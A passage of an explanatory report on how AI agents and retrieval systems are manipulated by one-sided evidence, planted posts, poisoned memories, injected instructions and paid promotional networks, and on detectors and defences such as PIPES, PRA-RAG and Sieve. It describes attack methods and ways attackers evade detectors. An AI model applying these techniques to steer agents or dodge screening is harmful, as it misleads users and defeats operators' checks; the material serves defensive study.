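|---|---|---|---|
| Work policy | 0.05 | −1.00 | −0.85 |
| Office investment | −0.30 | −0.55 | −0.85 |
| Where to hire | −0.15 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Judging performance | −0.60 | −0.90 | 0.35 |
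| Exceptions to the policy | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Team design | 0.00 | −0.90 | −0.35 |

Decisions about exceptions hardly changed in any model. Granite shifted by almost a full option on work policy, performance and team design, whereas LFM2.5 held steady on work policy and team design. Apertus shifted against the evidence on performance. A developer therefore cannot learn much about a model's other decisions by testing it on one.

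The short test predicted the effect of 45 posts well. Its average error was 0.17, compared with 0.44 for a prediction of no effect. Usman counted an effect of at least 0.20 in either direction as material. The short test flagged nine of the 18 combinations of model and decision, and all nine had a material effect with 45 posts. It missed four others that also did, so a combination that the test doesn't flag may still be materially affected.

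OpenAI's Codex agent was harder to sway. Usman ran it with GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and none of the 18 effects with 45 posts was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With Sol, four of the six decisions did not change. The largest shift was 0.40 of an option, on judging performance, whereas five posts had shifted the same decision by 0.70. This difference may be partly because the sets of 45 included ten neutral posts and the short sets had none. An agent that bases its answer on a handful of search results could still be easier to sway than one that reads dozens.

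Warning the open models that an untrusted system had chosen the documents reduced the average shift by only 0.025, which could be chance. Balanced evidence also moved the models' decisions, by an average of 0.12 to 0.48 from those they had made with no documents.

Usman points out that retrieval is meant to let relevant evidence change a decision. The test measures how much control someone gains by choosing the documents, but it doesn't establish which decision was right. All the evidence also concerns one subject, and no human readers checked that the opposing posts were equally persuasive.

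The October 2026 paper withdraws part of what Usman reported in May. The first version, *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* (2026), covered 2,785 decisions by four open models. In the clearest cases, a one-sided feed raised one choice's share of decisions from 5% to 100%. That version concluded that such a feed could tip a decision when the model was uncertain, but could not change one it already favoured. The persuasive posts in those tests differed in relevance, style and origin as well as in the side they took, so the shifts cannot be attributed to one-sided selection alone.

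The revision used matched posts and a proper baseline. The largest shift it found was 68% of decisions for Llama 3.2 3B, and it found no reliable difference between pushing the model towards its default and pushing it away. The first version had also varied the choice of posts and their order together. The revision varied them separately and found an effect only from the choice of posts.

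## Why manipulated inputs are hard to detect

A company that runs an AI agent could try to find manipulated inputs and remove them before the agent uses them. When someone has selected a one-sided set of honest documents, there is no false item to remove. A planted comment or an invented review, by contrast, is a separate piece of text that a program might recognise. Such a program, called a detector, typically scores each item and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Its accuracy is described by the true-positive rate, which is the share of manipulated items it flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of honest items it flags by mistake.

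### Planted text can be more fluent than honest text

Zhang and colleagues tested whether simple detectors could find sentences they had planted in forum pages for deep-research agents to read. They measured how well versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could predict the wording of 300 snippets with planted text and 300 clean ones of similar length. Developers use this kind of check because some attacks rely on computer-tuned gibberish, which is hard to predict with a language model (high perplexity).

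The results are given as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated item a more suspicious score *s* than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = Pr[*s*(manipulated) > *s*(honest)]

Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The three detectors scored 0.615, 0.650 and 0.675, so even the best one ordered only about two in three pairs correctly.

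The planted snippets were also easier to predict than the honest ones, probably because a language model wrote the planted text and forum users write less smoothly. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore tend to delete honest posts and keep the planted ones. The AUROC figures are for the opposite rule, which flags fluent text as suspicious and would penalise anyone who writes well.

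Checking the finished reports did not help either. Zhang and colleagues compared each altered report with the one the agent wrote for the same question without the attack. The average similarity in meaning was 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the agent, where 1 is the closest possible match. Pairs of clean reports on the same topic averaged only 0.72 to 0.80. Those pairs answered different questions, or different wordings of one question, which makes the altered reports look better by comparison. Two clean reports on exactly the same question would have been a fairer baseline. Still, a planted recommendation changes so little of a report that the result doesn't stand out, and in practice a defender has no clean version to compare it with.

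### What newer models recognise

GPT-2 is a weak judge by current standards. Zhang and colleagues calculated that having a language model screen every retrieved page would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, but they did not test the screening's accuracy.

The newest models are very good at a related task, recognising AI-written text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this on more than 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written ones and wrongly flagged only one of the 9,687 written by people. But those documents averaged about 750 words, while the planted sentences in the snippet tests had about 13.

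Whether AI wrote a text is also a poor guide to whether it is manipulative. A shop owner may ask an AI to write an accurate product description, and a paid promoter may write a misleading one by hand. *GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether detectors confuse AI authorship with manipulation. The researchers started with web pages from before October 2022, when nobody was yet optimising pages for AI-written answers. They made AI-polished and AI-written versions without this optimisation, then optimised other versions in eight ways. The table shows how often four detectors flagged three kinds of optimised page.

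| Detector | Open appeals to be ranked first | Light automated edits | Edits by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.7% | 15.4% | 3.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.7% | 26.9% | 7.4% |
| GPTZero | 96.1% | 19.2% | 7.4% |
| Pangram | 100% | 76.9% | 50.0% |

GPTZero and Pangram are commercial detectors of AI-written text. Pangram seems to do best, but its scores imply that it also flagged about 81% of the unoptimised AI-written pages and about 4% of the unoptimised pages that began as human writing, so it was mostly detecting AI authorship rather than optimisation. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are small, cheap models, so larger ones might do better.

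Chu and colleagues improved on these results by training a small model on pairs of pages, each made up of an original and an edited version. The model learned to give the edited version a higher score if an optimiser had changed it, and about the same score if an AI had only corrected the grammar. Accuracy rose from 83.9% to 93.1%. This training requires the original of each manipulated page, which a defender rarely has for pages on the live web.

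Strong models may also miss manipulation because they are working on another task. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) gave research questions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and placed falsified datasets where the agents could find them. The agents retrieved the false data in 84% of 450 runs but flagged the manipulation in only 6%. Some agents criticised the methods behind the genuine dataset and accepted the falsified one.

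Telling the agents to act as rigorous, critical scientists raised the detection rate to 30.7%. A structured audit raised it to 77.3%. The agents looked for papers that cited the data, checked for signs that other people had used it, searched for statistical oddities and compared related datasets. The most useful signs were disagreement with other datasets and simple anomalies, such as impossible values. The models could therefore find much of the manipulation once told how to look. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen simple, low-effort ways to falsify the data, and a more careful forger would avoid impossible values.

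### A limit that applies to every test

A better model can only make use of differences that exist. Suppose we sort items into kinds, and let *H*(*x*) be the share of honest items of kind *x* and *M*(*x*) the share of manipulated ones. The total variation distance between the two groups is

TV = ½ Σₓ |*M*(*x*) − *H*(*x*)|

It is 0 when the groups have the same mix and 1 when they have no kind in common. For any test whatsoever,

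true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV

The left-hand side equals the sum of *M*(*x*) − *H*(*x*) over the kinds that the test flags. This sum is largest when the test flags exactly the kinds that are more common among manipulated items. Since *M* and *H* each add up to 1, the positive differences balance the negative ones, so the positive differences add up to half the sum of the absolute differences, which is TV. A test that flags some kinds at random averages over these choices, so it can't beat the best one.

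As an example, suppose a shop sorts its reviews by tone.

| Tone | Honest reviews | Manipulated reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical or neutral | 50% | 20% | −30 points |
| Favourable | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Glowing | 10% | 30% | +20 points |

The distance is half of 30 + 10 + 20, or 30 points. Flagging only the glowing reviews catches 30% of the manipulated ones and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones, a gap of 20 points. Flagging the favourable reviews too raises those rates to 80% and 50%, a gap of 30 points, which is the largest possible using tone alone. A detector that catches 90% of manipulated reviews and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones would need a distance of at least 88 points.

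An attacker can shrink the distance between manipulated and honest text by imitating honest text. Praise for an invented restaurant can use the words diners use for real ones, so that only the name differs. False sensor readings that match a physically possible state pass the residual test for a similar reason.

The limit depends on the information the test uses. Adding an account's age or posting times to the tone of its reviews can increase the distance but cannot reduce it. Several items from one source also provide more information than a single item. Suppose the shop in the example above can examine 20 independent reviews from each account, and flags accounts with at least four glowing ones. It would then catch about 89% of manipulative accounts and flag 13% of honest ones, a gap of 76 points instead of 20.

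The distance is unknown for real web pages. The poor results with GPT-2 don't show that it is small, because another test might use differences unrelated to perplexity.

### When most alarms are false

A detector that catches most manipulated items and has a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 items are manipulated, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 2%. It flags 90 manipulated items and 1,998 of the 99,900 unmanipulated ones. Only 90 of its 2,088 alarms, about 4%, are correct.

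In general, if a share π of the items is manipulated, *t* is the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

The table gives this share for a detector that catches 90% of manipulated items.

| Manipulated items | 2% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 83% | 99% |

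Detectors look more reliable in experiments than they would in a real catalogue, because experiments usually contain far more manipulation. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for product listings and web passages written to persuade the model that ranks them. A language model rates each text for appeals to authority, popularity claims, urgency, attacks on competitors and stories that lead up to a verdict. The detector caught 89.6% of one type of attack and 96.2% of another, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of unmanipulated texts. In the test searches, the attacker controlled one of about ten listings, a share at which roughly 90% of alarms would be correct. If one listing in 1,000 were manipulated, only about 7% would be correct, and the other flagged sellers would lose their places in the ranking despite having done nothing wrong. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that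 a large catalogue would produce many false flags, so their system records a reason for each flag, which the seller can dispute.

Very low false-positive rates would solve this problem, but they may not hold on new material. If a manipulation detector matched Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AI-written text, with 97% detection and 0.01% false positives, about 91% of its alarms would be right even if only one item in 1,000 were manipulated. But Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that another detector had judged to be human-written. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, only 16% of the manipulation detector's alarms would be right. Desai and colleagues note that some of the flagged articles may really be AI-written, and so not false positives.

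A false-positive rate can also be meaningless if it is measured on the wrong honest examples. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrects an earlier figure for a detector of planted memories. The original test counted false alarms in sessions in which a defence had stopped an attack, rather than in ordinary use. The follow-up collected more than 4,000 sessions with only genuine memories, such as meeting times and project deadlines.

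### No reliable record of what was manipulated

Researchers need to know which items are manipulated to train or test a detector, and they often can't tell from the text alone. "This is the best vacuum cleaner I have owned" could come from a happy customer, an advertiser or a paid account. Researchers can label the examples they write themselves, but then they are measuring how well a detector finds their own attacks.

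Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *GEOHunter*, a study of a network of accounts that publishes paid promotional articles on Chinese websites for AI assistants to find. They invented a company and bought two articles for it from a vendor, so they could be certain those two were paid for, but they had to infer the status of every other article. When a person labelled 153 of the others as promotional or not, the labels matched the researchers' automatic ones in 89% of cases. Much of that agreement could have arisen by chance, since most of the network's articles are promotional. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.52.

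Even when a payment is known, the article may not be misleading. Tang and colleagues follow Chinese advertising rules, under which an unlabelled promotional article is covert advertising even if every word is accurate. If the article promotes the best available product, the user still gets a good recommendation. A detector of hidden payments and a detector of bad advice would therefore flag different sets of articles.

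An answer can agree with its sources and still repeat manipulated content. One of the network's clients is a bicycle brand, and the network's articles describe road bike makers as "one king and four queens", with the client as king. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, repeated this hierarchy in two of three answers. In one of them, it cited a network article and a page on a car website, which shared a 2,630-character passage. That answer agreed with its sources, and the two sources appeared to agree with each other. Tang and colleagues could not establish which page had copied the other. Google's AI Overviews named a rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

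Estimates of how common manipulation is are similarly uncertain. Chu and colleagues ran their improved detector on 10,095 live pages from search results and flagged 8.9% of them. The share was 7.0% among pages last modified in 2024 and 16.4% among those last modified in 2026. The detector's benchmark scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 12% of unoptimised AI-written pages, but only about 1% of unoptimised pages that began as human writing. If these rates hold on the live web, growth in ordinary AI-written pages could explain only part of the increase. Chu and colleagues describe their figures as estimates because they could not verify which live pages had been optimised.

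Users can't supply the missing information either, because a buyer normally tries only the recommended product. Someone who follows the advice and gets a decent vacuum cleaner has no reason to complain, even if a much better one cost the same. A company that relied on complaints or returns to find manipulation would notice it only when the recommended products were terrible.

Experiments with invented products avoid this difficulty, but real campaigns promote real products, which also attract genuine praise. AI assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers to relevant questions and the leading brands in 68%, but nobody knows how often they would have named the clients without the campaign. The number of articles published about a client had no clear relation to how often the assistants named it.

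### Detectors that look for hidden orders

Many existing detectors look for hidden instructions, which are easier to define than misleading claims. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this approach misses. Their program screens the documents a language model retrieves for contradictions, both within and between documents, and for phrases typical of injected instructions. They altered short factual documents in four ways, with about 15 altered cases in each test.

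| Change to the document | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Added instruction | 100% |
| Added contradiction | 53% |
| False qualifications or hedges | 20% |
| Swapped names or numbers | 0% |

With so few cases, the middle figures are imprecise. Some misses may also have happened because the model never retrieved the altered document, which the researchers still counted as a failure. But the program had little evidence to use in the last test, because a sentence with the wrong number looks just like one with the right number. Its overall accuracy in that test was still 85%, but a detector that never flagged anything would have scored the same, because 85 of the 100 cases were clean.

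A language model trained to object to harmful content is also poor at detecting commercial persuasion. In tests by Yu and colleagues, a safety classifier flagged at most 0.3% of the manipulated texts, since a boastful description of a car part contains nothing dangerous or abusive.

Kariyappa and colleagues tested PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, against their automated attacker, which could use false claims instead of orders. With Gemma 4 31B as the agent, PromptArmor lowered the attack success rate in all six groups of tasks, but attacks still succeeded 10.5% to 75% of the time, depending on the group.

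### Attackers who know the detector

A published detection rate is an average over the attacks in one test. An adaptive attacker can try many texts, discard those the detector flags and use the most effective one that remains. Protection against such an attacker depends on the detection rate for the effective text that is hardest to detect, which can be far below the average.

Yu and colleagues demonstrated this with a detector that measured only length. It reached an AUROC of 0.988 because the attacks in their collection had a median length of 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest texts. When they cut the attacks to a normal length, the detector's AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.51, no better than guessing.

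Shortening the text also made the attacks much weaker, reducing the share that reached the top three places from 51% to between 17.5% and 19%. A detector that attackers can evade may therefore still be useful if evading it removes most of the attack's benefit. The persuasion detector still distinguished the shortened attacks from honest texts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.96. At its original threshold, however, it lowered their success rate only to between 15% and 19%, because the attacks that worked contained too little persuasion to trigger it.

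Attackers can also evade detection by changing their method. The persuasion detector caught every text in two groups of 120 that used invented authorities or fake popularity. It caught only 0.8% of texts that listed every conceivable use for a product, although such texts improved the product's rank in 17.5% of searches. It flagged 70% of listings with invented expert quotations but under 3% of those with added statistics. Yu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the detector's full scoring rules, so it could do worse against a determined opponent.

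The Chinese promotional network may have adapted in a similar way. In March 2026, a national television broadcast used ranked product lists to illustrate manipulation of AI assistants. The share of the network's promotional articles on Bilibili with rankings in their titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% by September 2026. The bicycle campaign kept its rankings until early September, then changed abruptly. That month, 71 of its 80 articles took other forms, including supposed corrections of misleading rankings. The timing suggests evasion, but Tang and colleagues point out that clients might have begun buying different articles. In either case, a detector trained on the old titles would have missed many of the new ones.

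### Where detection works

Crude manipulation is often easy to find. In the tests above, detectors caught nearly all the text that openly asked to be ranked first and all the added instructions. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites research in which the search stage of AI assistants removed traditional search-engine spam, but text aimed at the model that writes the answer still worked.

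Repeated manipulation leaves evidence that is visible only when many texts are compared. Tang and colleagues used such evidence to map the promotional network. They searched three Chinese platforms for the names of its clients and examined the accounts that had written about them. They counted an account as a member if it promoted several clients, shared copied titles with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They identified 3,755 accounts this way. Most of the accounts' articles looked ordinary when read alone, but one set of titles for anti-wrinkle products appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. Accounts that regularly copied each other across platforms typically posted 32 minutes apart.

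They checked the rule against 72 Bilibili accounts that a person had labelled after seeing each account's full list of articles. Of the accounts the rule accepted, 92.3% belonged to the network, and the rule found 92.3% of the network accounts in the sample. The rarity of network accounts was less of a problem here because the search for client names had already removed most unrelated accounts. The rule accepted 2,397 of the 3,574 recently active Bilibili accounts that the search found. It would probably give many more false alarms if a platform applied it to every account.

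The signs of coordination remained after the articles changed format, because the vendor still had to publish for many clients through many accounts. A vendor who knew the rule could write new titles and spread the articles over several weeks, but this would take more work. The method is of little use against someone who posts one sentence from a long-standing personal account, because that person isn't copying partners or posting in bursts.

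## Defences that limit what an input can change

A company can also protect an agent by limiting how much any one input can affect the result, whether or not the input is malicious. AIOpsShield does this for server logs by removing all text an outsider could have supplied. ConfGuard does it for sensors by sending a person any prediction that doesn't fit normal wear. Shop listings, reviews and web pages need a different approach, because the agent has to read what outsiders wrote.

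### Checking each part against its source

PIPES, which Kariyappa and colleagues at NVIDIA published in August 2026, screens each tool's output before the agent receives it. They designed it to stop attacks like the one on the noodle order, where a merchant used its descriptive tags to claim a platform rating.

PIPES first splits the tool's output into parts that each have one source. A restaurant listing already has separate fields, such as name, price, rating and tags. Ordinary code checks the fields with a fixed format, such as numbers and yes-or-no values, and PIPES then treats them as trusted reference data. A language model checks the free-text fields against a contract, which describes who writes each field and what kind of information it may contain. The model sets two flags for each part *i*:

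*v*ᵢ(role) = 1 if the part contains information outside its permitted role

*v*ᵢ(rank) = 1 if the part contradicts a more trusted part about the same fact

PIPES treats the part as a violation if either flag is 1. A part is not a violation just because its source has little trust, so a merchant's ordinary description of its food passes. The claimed rating of 4.9 fails both checks because tags may not contain platform ratings and the rating field contains 3.9.

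An email or web page can be about almost anything, so a fixed contract would allow too much. For these, PIPES also uses the agent's recent history to work out what it was looking for. If the agent opened an inbox to find a login code from GitHub, a site for sharing software, PIPES expects a code from GitHub. It uses the sender identity verified by the email application and ignores any claim about identity in the message.

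The operator chooses whether PIPES responds to a violation by removing the offending part of the output, attaching a warning, blocking the whole output or asking a person. In the experiments, PIPES removed the entire part because rewriting it could have introduced new errors.

### PIPES against an attacker who reads its verdicts

Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES with 135 attacks on VitaBench's delivery, in-store and travel tasks, and 60 on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. As in the guardrail tests, an automated attacker had ten attempts at each attack and could read the defence's reasoning. It wrote new text for each defence. The table gives averages with Gemma 4 31B as the agent. DRIFT, one of the other defences, plans the permitted tool calls in advance, removes injected text and checks each call against the plan.

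| Defence | Attack success, VitaBench | Attack success, AgentDyn | Ordinary task success, VitaBench | Ordinary task success, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 96.7% |
| Action guardrail | 38.6% | 3.3% | 84.9% | 80.0% |
| PromptArmor | 19.1% | 48.3% | 85.8% | 96.7% |
| DRIFT | 17.9% | 5.0% | 84.4% | 81.7% |
| PIPES | 2.8% | 1.7% | 85.0% | 100% |

Across all six groups of tasks, PIPES cut the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 2.3%, and four of the 195 attacks succeeded against it. Ordinary task success was 92.5% with PIPES and 90.6% without any defence, but most of that gain comes from two extra AgentDyn tasks, so it is safer to conclude that PIPES did not measurably reduce it. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 21.6% to 1.1%, and ordinary task success rose from 84.0% to 86.5%.

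The VitaBench attacks left out the kind of lie that PIPES is least able to stop. Kariyappa and colleagues discarded from the test any attack in which information the field was allowed to contain could have justified the harmful action. That suited their aim of studying claims beyond a source's authority, but it means the 2.8% doesn't cover sellers who lie about their own products. For example, PIPES will accept a hotel's claim that a noisy room is quiet unless more trusted data contradicts it. A false number in a field the merchant fills in could do more damage, because PIPES would check only its format and then use it to judge other fields.

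The attacker and the screening model were both Gemma 4 31B, so a stronger attacker might find wording that the screening model accepts. Kariyappa and colleagues did not test attacks planted in several places at once, or cases where someone had forged the sender's identity or taken over a tool.

PIPES adds one model call for each tool output. It also needs accurate contracts, which the researchers prepared from the tools' documentation and up to ten ordinary values per field. They expect tool developers to publish such contracts. The contracts appear to matter more than the ranking of sources. In structured fields, nearly all the violations PIPES found were violations of a part's permitted role, and the ranking alone rarely caught one.

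### Medians and the price of a majority

A shop can combine a product's ratings in a way that stops a few of them from dominating. When two fake users rated a film 5 and three real ones rated it 2, the mean was 3.2 but the median was 2. If the attacker replaces one more real rating with a 5, the list becomes 2, 2, 5, 5 and 5. The mean rises to 3.8, but the median jumps to 5.

The median resisted the first two fakes completely only because the real users agreed. Suppose five real users give ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with a median of 3. Two fake ratings of 5 raise the median to 4, although the fakes are well short of a majority. In general, if fakes with the highest rating make up a share *f* of all ratings, and *f* is below one half, the median equals the honest rating at quantile

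*q* = 1 / (2(1 − *f*))

With no fakes, *q* is 0.5, the ordinary median. It rises to 0.625 with 20% fakes and to about 0.83 with 40%. The attacker can therefore move the result towards the most favourable honest ratings, but needs at least half of all ratings to move it beyond them.

Using a median also discards the opinions of honest minorities. If 51% of buyers give a kettle five stars and 49% give it one star because it leaks, its median rating is five stars, the same as for a kettle everyone likes. Some loss is unavoidable, because any recommender that is robust against *n* fake accounts must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each honest rater that grows with the logarithm of *n*. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* reports that nearest-neighbour methods, the kind Lam and Riedl attacked, can be highly susceptible to manipulation, while a class of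 linear methods is relatively robust.

A majority rule works only if an attacker can't cheaply become the majority. Most platforms require new users to enter a code sent to a phone number, and vendors sell these verifications in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced a daily index of verification prices on more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), a verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom in the year to July 2025. The global average for an Amazon account was $0.12. At that price, the 501 accounts needed to outvote 500 honest ratings would cost about $60.

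The real cost would be higher, partly because some verification attempts fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and more than 90% with another. A shop can also delete suspicious accounts or count only ratings from people who bought the product. Making accounts more expensive strengthens every majority rule, and regulation can help raise the price. A verification cost $4.93 in Japan, nearly fifty times the British price, which the researchers attribute to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules.

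### Majorities of documents

A research agent can apply the same idea to the passages it retrieves. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes RobustRAG, which splits the passages into separate groups and has the model answer from each group alone. One version then has the model write a final answer from the keywords that appear in many of those answers. A planted passage can corrupt only the answer from its own group, but the method needs many model calls.

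*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the repeated calls. In the main tests, it retrieves eight passages, forms every possible set of three and converts each set into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then looks for the set whose vector has the smallest radius that takes in more than half of all the sets' vectors. The model receives a weighted average of the vectors for the three passages in that set.

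The method's guarantee requires most of the sets to be free of planted text. With *K* passages, ε of them planted, and sets of size *n*, the condition is

C(*K* − ε, *n*) > ½ C(*K*, *n*)

where C(*K*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* passages from *K*. Eight passages give 56 sets of three. One planted passage leaves 35 clean sets, which is a majority, but two leave only 20. The guarantee therefore covers one planted passage in eight, far fewer than a median of eight ratings could tolerate. Tan and colleagues poisoned 20% of the passages, or 1.6 in eight, so some of their tests may have fallen outside it.

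The table shows results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, under the PoisonedRAG attack. Natural Questions and HotpotQA are collections of factual questions, and answering those in HotpotQA requires facts from more than one document.

| Defence | Attack success, Natural Questions | Correct answers, Natural Questions | Attack success, HotpotQA | Correct answers, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 26% | 48% | 17% |
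| RobustRAG | 9% | 66% | 24% | 56% |
| PRA-RAG | 1% | 62% | 3% | 37% |

PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, while RobustRAG took 26 to 27. Across six models and four kinds of attack, no more than 9% of attacks on PRA-RAG succeeded. But PRA-RAG answered far fewer HotpotQA questions correctly than RobustRAG did, perhaps because a fact that appears in only one passage can get lost in the average. An agent searching for a product could similarly miss a little-known one that is better than the popular options.

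These results are more informative than the guarantee, which only limits how far an attack can turn the averaged vector. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the limit averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. For comparison, vectors 90 degrees apart have no similarity. No majority method would have helped in the original PoisonedRAG tests, where the attacker wrote an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved passages.

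### Counting each claim once

Reviews can influence an agent through repetition alone. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ANTIDOTE* using 131,459 reviews of 2,085 products from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao. Only about 20% of the review text they sampled described anything specific. They took the product that a model had ranked last and added a sentence of empty praise to some of its reviews. The more reviews they altered, the higher the product rose, although the praise added no information about it.

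Their remedy, called Sieve, uses a language model to turn the reviews into a list of specific claims, such as a quiet motor or slow delivery. It discards general praise and treats different wordings of a claim as one. For each attribute *a*, with description *d* and a positive or negative sign *s*, it records

*x*(*a*, *d*, *s*) = 1 if at least one review makes the claim, and 0 otherwise

The value is the same whether one review mentions the quiet motor or 500 do. The agent then ranks the products using these lists instead of the reviews.

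In lists of about 50 products, Sieve limited the last-ranked product's rise to two places when all of that product's reviews contained empty praise written by the researchers. The product rose three or four places when a language model wrote the praise, and five to seven when that model had information about how Sieve worked.

Sieve was less effective against invented claims about specific features. The table shows how many places the last-ranked product gained with GPT-5.5 as the ranking model. The other defences are a cautionary instruction in the prompt, Yu and colleagues' persuasion detector, and SafeGEO, which also protects recommendation agents from manipulated content.

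| Defence | 20% of reviews altered | 60% altered | 100% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 28 | 40 |
| Cautionary instruction | 12 | 25 | 37 |
| Persuasion detector | 13 | 23 | 32 |
| SafeGEO | 10 | 21 | 30 |
| Sieve | 10 | 13 | 14 |

With Sieve, repeating the lies hardly helped the attacker, but a few lies still moved the product up ten places. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that Sieve doesn't check whether claims are true. An attacker could also invent many different virtues for the product, each of which would count as a new claim. The test with an attacker who knew about Sieve didn't cover this, because its rules barred the attacker from adding specific claims.

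Ignoring repetition also makes honest reviews less informative, because one complaint that a charger overheats counts as much as 500, and the agent can't tell a rare fault from a common one. Ignoring repetition could also make rival products easier to attack, since one fake complaint might do as much damage as a widespread fault. Hou and colleagues tested only attempts to promote a product.

Adding Sieve increased the text processed per recommendation from about 87,000 to 150,000 tokens and the time from 20 to 23 seconds, though a shop could prepare the lists in advance. The method relies on the language model to extract and group claims consistently. When the researchers kept the extraction but stopped merging repeated claims, empty praise moved the product up 13 places instead of two, which suggests that some of the praise got through the extraction step.

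ANTIDOTE also includes a search component, Forage, which runs four extra searches for product features that were rare in the earlier results, so the agent depends less on the products that one search happens to return. With both components, a recommendation took 34 seconds and about 197,000 tokens. The share of top-ten products that another language model judged suitable rose from 56.0% to 58.2%.

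### Blocking whole sources

An operator who doesn't trust forum comments can stop an agent from reading forums. Zhang and colleagues, who had planted recommendations in Reddit search results, tested this defence with Co-STORM. They ran the same 176 questions with and without a block on eight sites with user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia.

Blocking prevents exposure through those sites, but the agent didn't search for replacements. It retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports cited 12.9 sources instead of 14.9. The measured effect on report quality was tiny, although the paper's abstract concludes that blocking degrades the reports. A language model scored them for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. A separate measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

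Zhang and colleagues argue that these measures are too insensitive to reveal the loss. The score mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes, and the measure of variety doesn't fully capture what distinguishes informal, first-hand accounts. Both points are reasonable, but they mean the experiment can't show whether quality fell. A better test would ask people whether the reports answered questions that depend on experience, such as what happens when someone tries to cancel a broadband contract. OpenAI's deep-research system hardly ever cited user-generated content, so a commercial product can apparently work with very little of it.

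Blocking takes few resources to run, but it assumes that the operator can list the sites where strangers can write. An attacker can publish on a site that isn't listed. For example, a list of forums would not have blocked the fake institution's pages in Chen and colleagues' tests. The results for Co-STORM also may not apply to other agents. OmniThink retrieves only about six pages per question, so losing some could matter more.

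### Cross-checking with an independent source

An agent can also compare a claim with a second source before acting on it. Kariyappa and colleagues contrast PIPES with Schlichtkrull's proposal, in which the agent looks for documents that support or contradict the one it retrieved and judges which sources to trust. This search could expose the hotel's false claim about a quiet room, because former guests may have written about the noise.

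The benefit depends on whether the sources are independent. Suppose each of three sources has a 10% chance of containing the same false claim, and the agent believes whatever at least two of them state. If the sources are independent, the agent accepts the falsehood with a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If the second and third sources copy the first, reading them leaves the probability at 10%. If the attacker wrote all three, cross-checking can make the attack more effective. In Chen and colleagues' tests with Gemini 3 Flash, three planted sources that agreed were about twice as effective as one.

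The most useful second source is therefore one that the attacker can't write to, even if it is less detailed. An agent that compares suppliers could check a claim about past deliveries against its own company's purchase records. Each check takes at least one more search or tool call, so an operator might limit checks to the claims that the recommendation depends on.

The structured audit that helped Gyevnár and colleagues' agents detect falsified data included comparing related datasets. It also used several other methods, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of this cross-checking.

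### Monitoring the telemetry

Some agents choose tools by how often each has worked before, so false reports of success or failure can change their recommendations. Zhang and colleagues (not the team that studied Reddit) propose three checks for the system that collects these reports.

The operator first compares the events that users' programs sent with those the analysis system received. A mismatch may mean someone altered or deleted reports in transit. The operator also looks for any account that supplies an unusually large share of the results, such as 90% of a tool's failures. Finally, the operator reviews changes to the scoring rules, because an attacker who can edit them could make the system count a page-not-found error as a success.

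The second check would stop a crude version of the attack on software libraries. Suppose a secure library has 20 genuine failures in 1,000 runs, and an attacker adds 100 false ones from a single account. That account supplies 83% of the reported failures, so it is easy to find. If the attacker spreads the false reports over 100 accounts, each supplies less than 1%. Comparing the events sent and received would not help in either case, because the attacker's own programs send the false reports and the system receives them unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also suggest looking for ratings that arrive at fixed intervals, which could reveal a script, but an attacker can vary the timing.

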